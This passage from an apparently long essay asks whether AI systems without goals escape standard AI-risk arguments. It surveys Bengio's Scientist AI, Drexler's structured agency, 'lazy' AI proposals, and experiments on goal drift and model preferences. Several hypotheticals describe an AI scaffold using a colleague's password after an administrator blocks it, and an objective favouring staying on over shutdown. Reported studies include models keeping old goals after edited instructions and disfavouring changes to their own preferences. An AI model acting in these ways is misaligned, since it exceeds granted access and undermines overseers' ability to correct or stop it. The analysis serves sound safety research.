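In the first round, the predictor gives patch A 55% and patch B 70%. The scaffold installs B, which fails because it requires software that the server lacks. In the second round, the predictor takes the failure into account and gives A 55%, B 5%, and a new patch C, which installs the missing software first, 90%. The scaffold installs C, which closes the hole.

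The predictor, considered alone, shows no goal. It received five questions and returned five numbers, and it would have answered just as accurately if the scaffold had been written to keep the hole open. It kept nothing from one question to the next except what the scaffold wrote into them. The predictor and scaffold together did pursue a goal, because they steered towards one outcome and took a new route when they met an obstacle. That behaviour comes from a few lines of code that choose the option with the highest probability and try again after a failure.

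The combined system can also behave in the ways that make people worry about AI systems with goals. Suppose an administrator blocks the scaffold's account because its patches are disrupting appointments, and one of the next candidates uses a colleague's password. The predictor may accurately give this candidate a 95% chance of working. The scaffold then picks it, even though no component has the goal of defying the administrator.

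In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio's group acknowledges that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. Their answer is a guardrail that uses the predictor to estimate how much a proposed release would increase the risk of a specified harm, and blocks the release if the increase is too large.

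The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the harm happens. Suppose the threshold is 1. A patch that raised the chance of losing patient records from 1% to 3% would raise the log-odds by about 1.1, so the guardrail would block it. The guardrail would allow a patch that raised the chance from 20% to 30%, because the log-odds would rise by only about 0.5, even though this patch adds five times as many percentage points of risk. People choosing a threshold need to know that it allows larger increases in probability for harms that are already likely than for rare ones.

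The paper's safety analysis also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious option. That assumption fails for the hospital, because leaving a security hole open is also dangerous, and the paper says that such cases need separate analysis. Many acceptable steps can also add up to an unacceptable result. The theorem requires a limit on the total risk from all the releases, which checking them one at a time doesn't guarantee.

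Even so, putting the goal in the scaffold has an advantage, because anyone who can read the code can see that the goal is to close the hole, and can change it or limit the attempts to five. Nobody can yet do this reliably with a goal that training has put somewhere in billions of weights. But the standard risk argument applies to whatever system people run, and if they run the loop, that system pursues a goal.

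A similar question arises when Scientist AI helps with research. Bengio and colleagues propose an experiment generator that favours experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theories are true, which humans can then carry out. An experiment scores zero if its result would be the same under every theory, and one bit if it would decide between two equally likely theories. But a system could pursue a high score for gaining information, and Bengio and colleagues recognise that it might favour tampering with the source of the information. The design therefore needs safeguards once it starts to recommend actions, and they would exclude tampering from the experiments it considers and have the guardrail check the rest.

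### Drexler's division of labour

Drexler accepts that large projects have goals, but tries to organise the work so that no AI system has to adopt a project's goal as its own. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as a comprehensive set of services instead of a single agent. It argued that self-modifying agents would be much less useful by the time they became easy to build, because the world would already have superintelligent-level capabilities without them.

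He has since put more emphasis on how the services fit together. In *The Resource Frame*, a January 2026 revision of his essay on why AI systems don't want anything, he calls the arrangement a Structured Agency Architecture. Suppose a government wants to build a flood barrier. The parts would work like this:

- Planning systems take in the government's aim and produce competing plans as documents that people can read.
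- Analytical systems take in the plans and look for flaws, and human officials choose a plan or ask for changes.
- Other systems carry out specific tasks, such as ordering steel, each with a fixed budget and limited authority.
- Assessment systems compare the results with the plan and report back to everyone else.

Drexler mentions several ways a goal could enter a system, including learning from human behaviour, reinforcement learning in an environment, designs that maintain a goal over time, and companies that set AI to maximise profit. His main protection is to give each system a bounded task. A system that has to order 4,000 tonnes of steel by June within a budget would gain little from a larger budget and nothing from still running in July. In a post on open agencies, Drexler adds that a planning model treats the goal as a prompt, so it has no reason to resist when someone changes it.

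The arrangement as a whole still has a goal. If the first site for the barrier proves unsuitable, the planners will find another, and the barrier will get built. Drexler claims that the goal belongs to the people who choose the plans. He compares this to how human institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon even though nobody involved understood the whole project.

The comparison partly supports Drexler. It shows that divided organisations can do enormous things, but not that they always stay within their purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects after a vaccine had largely defeated the disease. Drexler could reply that this happened because the staff had hopes and careers of their own. He says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI components can be more stable and bounded than people, who bring their own ambitions.

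A harder problem is that one role may need most of the intelligence. Drexler's post makes clear that a very capable model could fill any of the roles, so he isn't relying on weak components. A system that can plan a country's defence against a pandemic probably understands people, institutions and biology well enough to be dangerous if it has a goal of its own. Dividing up the work would give others a chance to notice that danger but wouldn't remove it.

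Drexler relies on competing planners, critics and monitors, whose opposed roles should make it hard for them to conspire. This works better the more the systems differ, because copies of one model would tend to miss the same dangers. Drexler recommends diverse systems, but diversity costs money and is difficult to measure.

He also argues that the burden of proof favours him. He says his opponents have to show that dangerous autonomy appears in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas he "requires only an existence claim" that some capable systems can remain bounded and steerable. That claim, if established, would refute the universal premise but not the weaker ones. But establishing it takes an existing system or at least a complete design, and he says the essay doesn't provide detailed architectures.

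### Training a system not to try too hard

Another idea is to let the system have a goal but make it lazy. Yudkowsky and Soares, who have already conceded that a passive AI is possible in theory, argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that even real laziness wouldn't be safe. A lazy AI might build another AI that isn't lazy, just as a lazy person would gladly create a hard-working servant if doing so were easy.

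This argument against laziness works if the AI counts only its own effort, but not if it counts all the computing done on its behalf. Suppose an AI can finish a job with 10 hours of computing, or use 3 hours to build a helper that will then run for 500 hours. Under the first rule, it builds the helper. Under the second, the helper takes 503 hours in total, so the AI does the job itself. Drexler relies on something like the second rule when he says that doing a bounded task well means using as few resources as possible. That rule is harder to enforce because the AI or its developers must track everything the helper uses, including resources that nobody reports.

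Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection is that nobody could reliably train such a rule into a very capable system. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a huge international effort to penalise AI for doing more than a problem requires. They predict this would produce a "surface patch". The AI would talk and act like a lazy person in ordinary cases but stop being lazy as developers pushed it to do something as hard as curing cancer. They also doubt that people's modest ambitions are very reassuring. Someone who says they don't want to change the world might still wipe out malaria if a trustworthy genie offered to do it, because what people bother to do depends on how easy it is.

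Their main reason is simplicity. They think planning that just pushes the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than planning that pushes a little, avoids pushing too much, and never builds anything that would push harder. They present this as a lesson from past research and a prediction about superintelligence, so present-day models can't settle it. But it seems reasonable to worry about a restriction that a system must apply to every plan it makes, when a single exception could get around it.

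This argument is much weaker against a system with no goal at all. Bengio and colleagues also appeal to simplicity, saying that adding a hidden agent makes a theory longer. The two claims are compatible, since it may be simplest to have no goal, more complicated to pursue one, and most complicated to pursue one with restraint. If so, an honest predictor is a better training target than a lazy agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would still object that developers don't know how to reliably give AI any disposition, including a disposition to report probabilities honestly.

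Drexler tries to avoid the need for a passive temperament. He says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that resistance to correction isn't a problem "when plans include plans for revising plans". The flood-barrier plan might require the builders to stop after the first test pile, send the measurements to the planners, and wait for a new decision. Revising the plan would then be part of carrying it out, so a system doing its job would have no reason to resist.

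This is also a fairly good answer to Soares's point that nobody can write a complete plan for a long series of experiments, because the plan only has to cover the next experiment and who will decide what comes after it. But waiting for approval slows the work. If a project involves 1,000 decisions and each waits a day for approval, the delays add up to almost three years, so the project's owners will want to let the AI make most of the decisions. And a plan can require the builders to stop, but whether they do depends on how training has shaped them. The written plan removes one reason for a system to resist correction, but the system may still have other reasons that came from its training.

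### What people have built so far

Parts of Drexler's scheme are already in use. He points out that developers now commonly combine several models and ordinary programs in one product, and that a model can stay fixed after training. Human organisations have long tested the division of work into planning, choosing, acting and assessing. But nobody has tested it with superhuman systems in every role, which is the case the argument is about.

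Scientist AI is further from a working system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers could train neural networks to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their probability, but only for short theories in particular fields and with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Bengio's team planned to first adapt an existing language model as a guardrail, and later train a full Scientist AI from scratch.

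The July 2026 paper is theoretical. It specifies what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm, and its case for accuracy applies in the limit of enough data and computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It proposes experiments to test those assumptions and says the organisation is already researching agentic extensions.

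In one test, researchers would train many predictors, group them by training loss and search each group for dangerous ones. In a cheaper test, they would retrain an ordinary language model using the new data and objective. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* says this could provide evidence about whether the method improves safety and accuracy. But the finished design isn't supposed to start from a language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. If the retrained model showed signs of a goal, researchers would have to work out whether the new training had produced the goal or had only failed to remove it.

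## Large effects produced without goals

Nobody has yet built a full Scientist AI or tried Drexler's scheme with superhuman systems, so neither provides evidence of what goal-free systems do in practice. But bacteria, a runaway computer program and several kinds of AI have already had large effects without aiming at them, and in some cases they took resources from others.

### How bacteria filled the air with oxygen

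Before life on Earth, oxygen made up about one part in a trillion of the air at the surface, according to *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*. Cyanobacteria changed this. They use sunlight to split water, which releases oxygen as a by-product, as *Three enzymes governed the rise of O2 on Earth* explains. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) estimates that about 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen rose at least a thousandfold, from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to between 1% and 10% of it.

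Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, connects the rise in oxygen with ice ages when glaciers nearly reached the equator, because oxygen suppressed methane and other gases that had kept the planet warm. An oxygen-rich environment was also a precondition for eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Cyanobacteria seem to have existed long before they took over. Olejarz and colleagues explain the delay with a model in which they compete with an older group of bacteria that also lived on sunlight. Both groups need phosphate, but the older one also needs dissolved iron or a similar chemical, because it doesn't get its electrons from water. With one set of numbers from the paper, in arbitrary units, the model works like this:

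1. Iron enters the sea at a rate of 100 and phosphate at a rate of 80. The older bacteria thrive and leave only about 0.05 units of phosphate in the water. Cyanobacteria need 0.1 to replace the cells that die, so they survive only in a few favourable places.
2. The supply of iron slowly falls. The older bacteria use slightly less phosphate, and once the iron supply drops below 89.9, the phosphate they leave exceeds 0.1. Cyanobacteria start to spread.
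3. Their oxygen reacts with the iron and removes it from the water. About 9 units of dissolved iron remain, but the older bacteria now need 10.
4. If the iron supply recovers to 95, the older bacteria still can't return. It would have to rise above about 98.8.

The threshold in step 2 comes from a simple condition. The older bacteria keep cyanobacteria out as long as

*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> > (*c* + 1)(*c* − 1) / *c*,

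where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are the supplies of iron and phosphate, and *c* measures how fast cyanobacteria reproduce. Here *c* is 10, so the right-hand side is 9.9. The takeover isn't always this hard to reverse. If geological processes remove oxygen 25% faster, the same model gives a gradual change that a recovery in the iron supply can undo.

Other researchers put more weight on changes in volcanic gases or on hydrogen escaping into space, but this explanation shows how cyanobacteria could have deprived their rivals of a source of electrons that the cyanobacteria themselves didn't need. Someone trying to eliminate a competitor might do this deliberately, but for the cyanobacteria it would have been a side effect of their waste.

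It is harder to say how many organisms died. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* describes the evidence for a mass extinction of microbes as scant, but considers mass mortality a reasonable inference because oxygen was toxic to most life at the time. Not all of the vulnerable microbes disappeared. *Rational engineering of facultative anaerobiosis enables commensal survival in the oxygenated gut* points out that bacteria that can't grow in oxygen are still widespread in places without it, including the gut.

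Cyanobacteria show that something can transform a planet without aiming to. Nothing was steering the atmosphere towards a particular amount of oxygen. After the initial rise, the level may have climbed to as much as 40% of today's and then collapsed, according to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*. In their effect on the atmosphere, cyanobacteria resemble the simplest kind of goal-free system, which only turns inputs into outputs. But natural selection favours organisms that keep themselves alive and reproduce, which is why Drexler contrasts them with AI systems. Cyanobacteria therefore don't show that something with no goal-like behaviour at all can transform a planet.

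### A program that copied itself too often

In November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling in which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the network's security was. He designed the program to use little computing time and to check whether each computer already had a copy. If the computer reported that it didn't, the program copied itself. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he made the program copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported having one.

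Morris underestimated how often copies of the program would query each computer. Suppose every computer already has one copy, and each copy queries seven computers a day. All the answers are yes, so each copy makes one new copy a day and the total doubles daily. After ten days, the average computer would be running about a thousand copies. Morris expected routine shutdowns, typically every week or two, to clear the copies away, but the program overloaded computers within hours. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the instructions until it was too late.

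The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is unreliable. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, traces it to an estimate that the program had infected 10% of the machines at one university, which someone then applied to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure is probably too low, because two laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500. The program destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days, so the longest-lasting effect was probably people's response, which included setting up emergency centres for computer security.

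The Morris worm followed fixed rules, like Grace's household robot with its enormous list of reflexes. It had several ways to enter a computer and could try another when one failed, but it couldn't add to the ones Morris had written. Morris wanted the worm to spread, but neither he nor anyone else wanted it to overload the computers.

### Taking resources without trying to

Cyanobacteria and the Morris worm both took resources from others by copying themselves. Each new cell needs phosphate, and each new copy of the worm needed processing time. If nothing limits the copying, it continues until too little is left for others.

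Bostrom gives a different reason to expect a system to acquire resources, which is that they would help it achieve a goal. Removing the goal removes that reason but doesn't prevent copying. A system without a goal can therefore still compete with people or other systems, and its designers can't rule this out by showing that it has no goal.

Such a competitor should be easier to stop than one that pursues a goal, because it doesn't look for a way around whatever stops it. If iron had stayed plentiful, cyanobacteria would not have searched for another way to starve their rivals. But preventing a takeover is easier than reversing it. In the model, keeping the iron supply above 89.9 prevents the takeover, while reversing it requires a supply above 98.8.

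Most AI models don't copy themselves, but people copy the ones they find useful, and every copy needs chips and electricity. Models can therefore compete for these resources, just as self-copying programs can.

### Predicting proteins and storms

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its typical error for a protein's backbone in a blind test was about the width of an atom, and that the next best method's error was nearly three times as large. A public database now offers more than 200 million predicted structures. By late 2025, more than three million researchers had used AlphaFold, according to Google DeepMind.

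AI weather models work in a similar way. GraphCast takes the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later, then repeats the step to forecast up to ten days ahead. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) reports that GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths in that year's Atlantic season.

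AlphaFold and weather-forecasting models are clear examples of systems that only map inputs to outputs. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and does nothing further with it. A chemist may use the structure to decide which molecules to test as drugs, and officials may use a hurricane forecast to decide which towns to evacuate, so the effects depend on people who have goals of their own.

Training a weather model for accuracy is also safer than training a system to predict people, because people, unlike hurricanes, can react to a published forecast. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it.

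Both kinds of model use computing power and can draw money and users away from older methods, but they also depend on those methods. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories, and GraphCast learned from decades of observations that a conventional weather model had combined into a consistent record.

These cases show that a system's effects can be far broader than its skills. They don't refute even the universal premise, because that premise is about systems with much broader abilities.

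### Feeds that hold attention

A recommender system ranks posts or videos, often by how likely a user is to click or how long the user will probably watch. Drexler says that social media algorithms have produced addiction, polarisation and an erosion of shared reality without pursuing goals of their own. These would be very large effects, but he doesn't offer experimental evidence for them, and the results of the best field experiments are more mixed.

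In late 2020, researchers working with Meta gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation didn't measurably change (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*).

A later experiment suggests that switching off a ranked feed may not reveal the effects it has already had. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users' opinions on some political questions more conservative, but the opposite switch had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they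 kept following those activists after the ranking stopped. The ranked feed had no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reranked X feeds so that some users saw less content expressing hostility to political opponents and others saw more. After ten days, users' feelings about the opposing party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. That shift is small for one person but could matter across a platform with hundreds of millions of users. The experiments support Drexler's claim that recommenders can change people, but they don't establish anything as drastic as an erosion of shared reality.

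A system can influence people without having the goal of changing them. Suppose ten posts would hold a user's attention for one minute, two minutes, and so on up to ten. For the first nine, the value to the user, on a scale from 0 to 9, equals the number of minutes. The tenth is an infuriating rumour with no value. Time and value are still positively correlated across the ten posts, at about 0.45, but a system that shows whatever will hold attention longest picks the only worthless one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that a measure can be correlated with what people want and still be bad to maximise.

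A recommender that predicts watching time and sorts posts by that prediction is close to a simple input-output system. One trained to maximise a user's watching time over a whole year might instead learn to make someone angrier today because angry people watch more next month, and to try something else with people who don't get angry. It would then be pursuing a goal about the user rather than the list of posts. The company is also part of the larger system, since its engineers adjust the ranking when people start to leave. The resource at stake is people's time, and the Meta experiment suggests that a ranked feed is good at capturing it.

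### The mathematics of 2026

AI had a large effect on mathematics in 2026, when AI systems solved a number of well-known open problems.

People supplied the goal by choosing which problem to solve, so the systems best fit the description of something that pursues a task it is given and then stops. They do have a goal during the task. A system looking for a long proof has to notice that an approach has failed and try another while still aiming at the same theorem. The results show that people can direct very capable systems at a target they choose, which supports Christiano's view that a prompt can determine what a system pursues. They don't show that a system can be this capable without pursuing anything.

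Of these examples, the mathematical systems have the most general problem-solving ability and most clearly pursue goals. This fits Soares's claim that the two go together, although a few examples chosen for other reasons can't establish a trend.

These systems could also compete with people for work, even though nobody gave them that aim. If AI could do part of a mathematician's research, a university might hire fewer mathematicians, whether or not the AI had any goals.

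### Steering and opposition

Something without a goal can greatly affect the world, either through side effects that build up or through answers that people act on. It remains an open question whether a system could, even in principle, carry out a complicated project by itself without pursuing a goal.

In most of these cases, the direction came from outside the system that had the effect. Evolution shaped cyanobacteria over a very long time, and people chose which proteins to study and which theorems to prove. This is compatible with Soares's argument that any arrangement that completes a difficult project must include some part that keeps bringing the work back toward the target. AlphaFold can help produce a new drug without having that goal because the chemists who use it do.

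None of these systems defeated an opponent who kept adapting to what it did. Hurricanes don't react to forecasts, and conjectures don't react to attempts to settle them. The Morris worm did face intelligent opponents, but programmers quickly stopped it by disconnecting their computers, finding the flaws it was using and distributing repairs. Morris had foreseen one countermeasure, the false yes, and had written a response to it, but the program couldn't devise a response to anything he hadn't foreseen.

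This bears on step 5 of the standard argument, in which AI systems win a conflict with humans. A goal-free system seems badly suited to winning such a conflict, because it has no reason to try something else when people block it, but it may not face opposition if people don't notice it. The worm attracted attention by making computers fail, but experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks while altering files.

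### Harm without hostility

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI could contribute to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control without being hostile or intending any harm. However, most of their discussion of why AI need not be malevolent concerns systems that have an objective, rather than goal-free systems.

A hostile system aims to harm people, so it must have a goal, but a system with a goal need not be hostile. The paperclip-maker in the familiar thought experiment doesn't aim to harm people, but it could destroy them to use their atoms. Lacking hostility is therefore a much weaker condition than lacking goals, and showing that an AI isn't hostile doesn't show that the standard argument fails to apply to it.

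Sienicki and Sienicki's treatment of shutdown shows the difference. A system's objective favours staying on if

*V*(continue) > *V*(stop),

where *V* is the expected value of each course of action according to that objective. Suppose a system's only objective is that a bridge gets finished. The chance is 90% if the system keeps running and 60% if people switch it off and finish the work themselves. The objective then favours staying on, with no hostility involved. If a better system is ready to take over and would raise the chance to 95%, the same objective favours shutdown. For a goal-free system there is no *V* to compare, so this reason for resisting shutdown doesn't arise. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even when the objective favours staying on, a trained system may not act on it.

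An AI system can also contribute to a disaster without having an objective. A person can do something terrible with a system that works as intended. An organisation can cause a disaster through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable to the people who made them. Suppose every supermarket chain in a country orders food using the same forecasting model, and the model badly underestimates demand during a heatwave. All the chains run short in the same week, and none has a surplus to sell to the others. The model has no goal, and it may be more accurate on ordinary days than the methods it replaced.

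Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as only one of seven dimensions of a risk. Others include whether the source is a human or an AI, and whether the harm comes from one system or from several interacting. Chin avoids the term "threat modeling" because it suggests that somebody is making a threat, which isn't true of every risk. Chin lists developing non-agentic AI as a measure for risks that come from AI, but not for risks that come from humans. This seems right, since a goal-free system that can design a virus is still dangerous if someone wants to use it for that.

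These analyses establish that catastrophe doesn't require hostility, but they give little indication of how likely a catastrophe without goals would be. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate probabilities, and they insist that each step from a local failure to extinction needs its own evidence. In the standard argument, the harm would continue because a system pursuing a goal works around people's attempts to stop it. After an accident like the food shortage, people can usually find the cause and correct it.

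The exception may be a gradual loss of control. People could hand over one decision after another because the AI's advice is better than their own judgment, until nobody remembers how to run a power grid or a central bank without it. Sienicki and Sienicki count this as an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose any realistic way to regain their influence. A system without goals wouldn't resist if people tried to take the decisions back, but by then they might not be able to make those decisions themselves.

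## Experiments on whether models pursue goals consistently

The debate about goal-free systems is increasingly about language models, which researchers can test directly. Some experiments measure how reliably a model pursues a goal it is given, and others look for stable goals of its own. A taxi driver who always reaches the right address is very good at pursuing assigned goals, but we can't infer from this where the driver would like to go. If the driver kept finding reasons to pass a cousin's restaurant, we would suspect a goal that no passenger had set.

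Most of the evidence is about assigned goals, which are easier to study because the experimenter knows what they are. Nearly all of it comes from models much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

### Ability and effort

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this measure:

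goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score).

A model that acts at random gets 0. One that makes full use of its abilities gets 1, even if those abilities are poor.

The models worked in a simple world of blocks described in text. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the readings had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully during the full task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 17.4 cm, and the model's real ones 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15), or 0.75.

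Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs on each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

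The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all the main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model. It is also distinct from ability. GPT-4o, for example, could build a specified set of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than weaker models when it had to plan the towers as well. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

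A low score is hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A model could therefore score 0.75 because it doesn't pursue any goal very hard, or because it also pursues another goal. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt.

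### Mazes and mistaken maps

A model may also look aimless because it is wrong about where things are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read a model's internal representation of its surroundings. They studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved one square at a time through mazes drawn in text. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they made ten mazes and ran the model ten times on each.

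The model made more mistakes in larger and more crowded mazes. But rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference, so the model seemed to respond to the task rather than to incidental details of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model first fetched the key and then reached the goal in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected this key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This looks like a weak version of the agent that came to pursue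 keys instead of chests, though here the model usually reached its goal.

To see how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe was right for roughly 70% of squares. It located the model and its goal approximately but often missed walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze that the probe reconstructed. Many apparent lapses may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

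I would not rely heavily on that 58%, because a wrong move can fit a mistaken map by luck. Overall, the reconstructed maze matched about 83% of the model's moves, compared with 87% for the real maze. Arghal and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the model uses the map their probes read.

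They also found some evidence of planning. A probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time from activity recorded just after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. Predicting the first five moves was much harder. The best result was about 7%, using activity recorded before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

### Losing hold of a goal

These mazes take a few dozen moves at most, whereas Soares expected AI systems to come to want things as they became able to complete long tasks. Over a long run, a model may move away from the goal it started with. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. A model managing the fund is instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock suits only one of these goals. News stories and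 emails from colleagues and investors then push the model towards the other goal, without instructing it to switch.

The drift score is the fall in the share of available money that goes into the right stocks when the model is under this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models, with 20 random variations of each set-up and some runs of more than 100,000 tokens (words or word-fragments). When the instructions simply gave profit as the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding a few sentences that called profit the model's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

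In a harder test, each model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after switching back, although in the hardest conditions it didn't always sell the ones it already had.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the models' context. Replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. Models that drifted most in the original test also tended to do worst when the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with meaningless text, as if they were copying whatever pattern came before. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

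*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, running each set-up ten times. Under the original pressure, the newer models showed practically no drift in 30 steps. The researchers then gave each of these models the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the newer model continue the run for ten more steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift and generally made it worse. Claude and the version of Gemini that reasons before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

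In another test, a model worked towards profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then edited its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, though Claude mostly switched when it could reason first.

This persistence more likely came from 15 steps of past behaviour outweighing one edited instruction than from a model defending its goal. The model may not even have noticed that instruction. A model defending its goal would have had no reason to adopt a different one from a weaker model's records, as Qwen3 did. If past behaviour did outweigh the instruction, the goal comes from the surrounding text, much as Christiano suggests, but from all of it and not only the part the user thinks of as the instruction.

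Menon and colleagues got different results in a simulated emergency room, so the effect of a bad record depends a good deal on the setting, though they ran each experiment only five times. They also point out that less drift has risks. A model must hold on to a goal for a long time to carry out a long deception, and a model that resists every distraction might also resist correction.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

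The best-known evidence that models have goals of their own comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They took 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

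P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84% of the time.

Such utilities predicted the choices of larger language models more accurately. Circular preferences, like those of the tea drinker in the money pump, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. When the largest models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

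Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to assign low utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

One objection is that these preferences may be unstable in ways the utilities don't show. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between them. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate a preference, but it removes an inconsistency that would matter when predicting a single decision. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about the economic content of a choice from insensitivity to features that should be irrelevant. For example, a model might never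 take £10 over £20, yet choose differently on a gamble when somebody relabels the options. The paper leaves open whether the preferences it measures would stay the same after deliberation or in a different setting.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) gives stronger evidence against the idea that these preferences are goals. Zhou and Ackerman found the same sort of coherence in seven newer models. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then tested whether the models would work harder for what they seemed to prefer.

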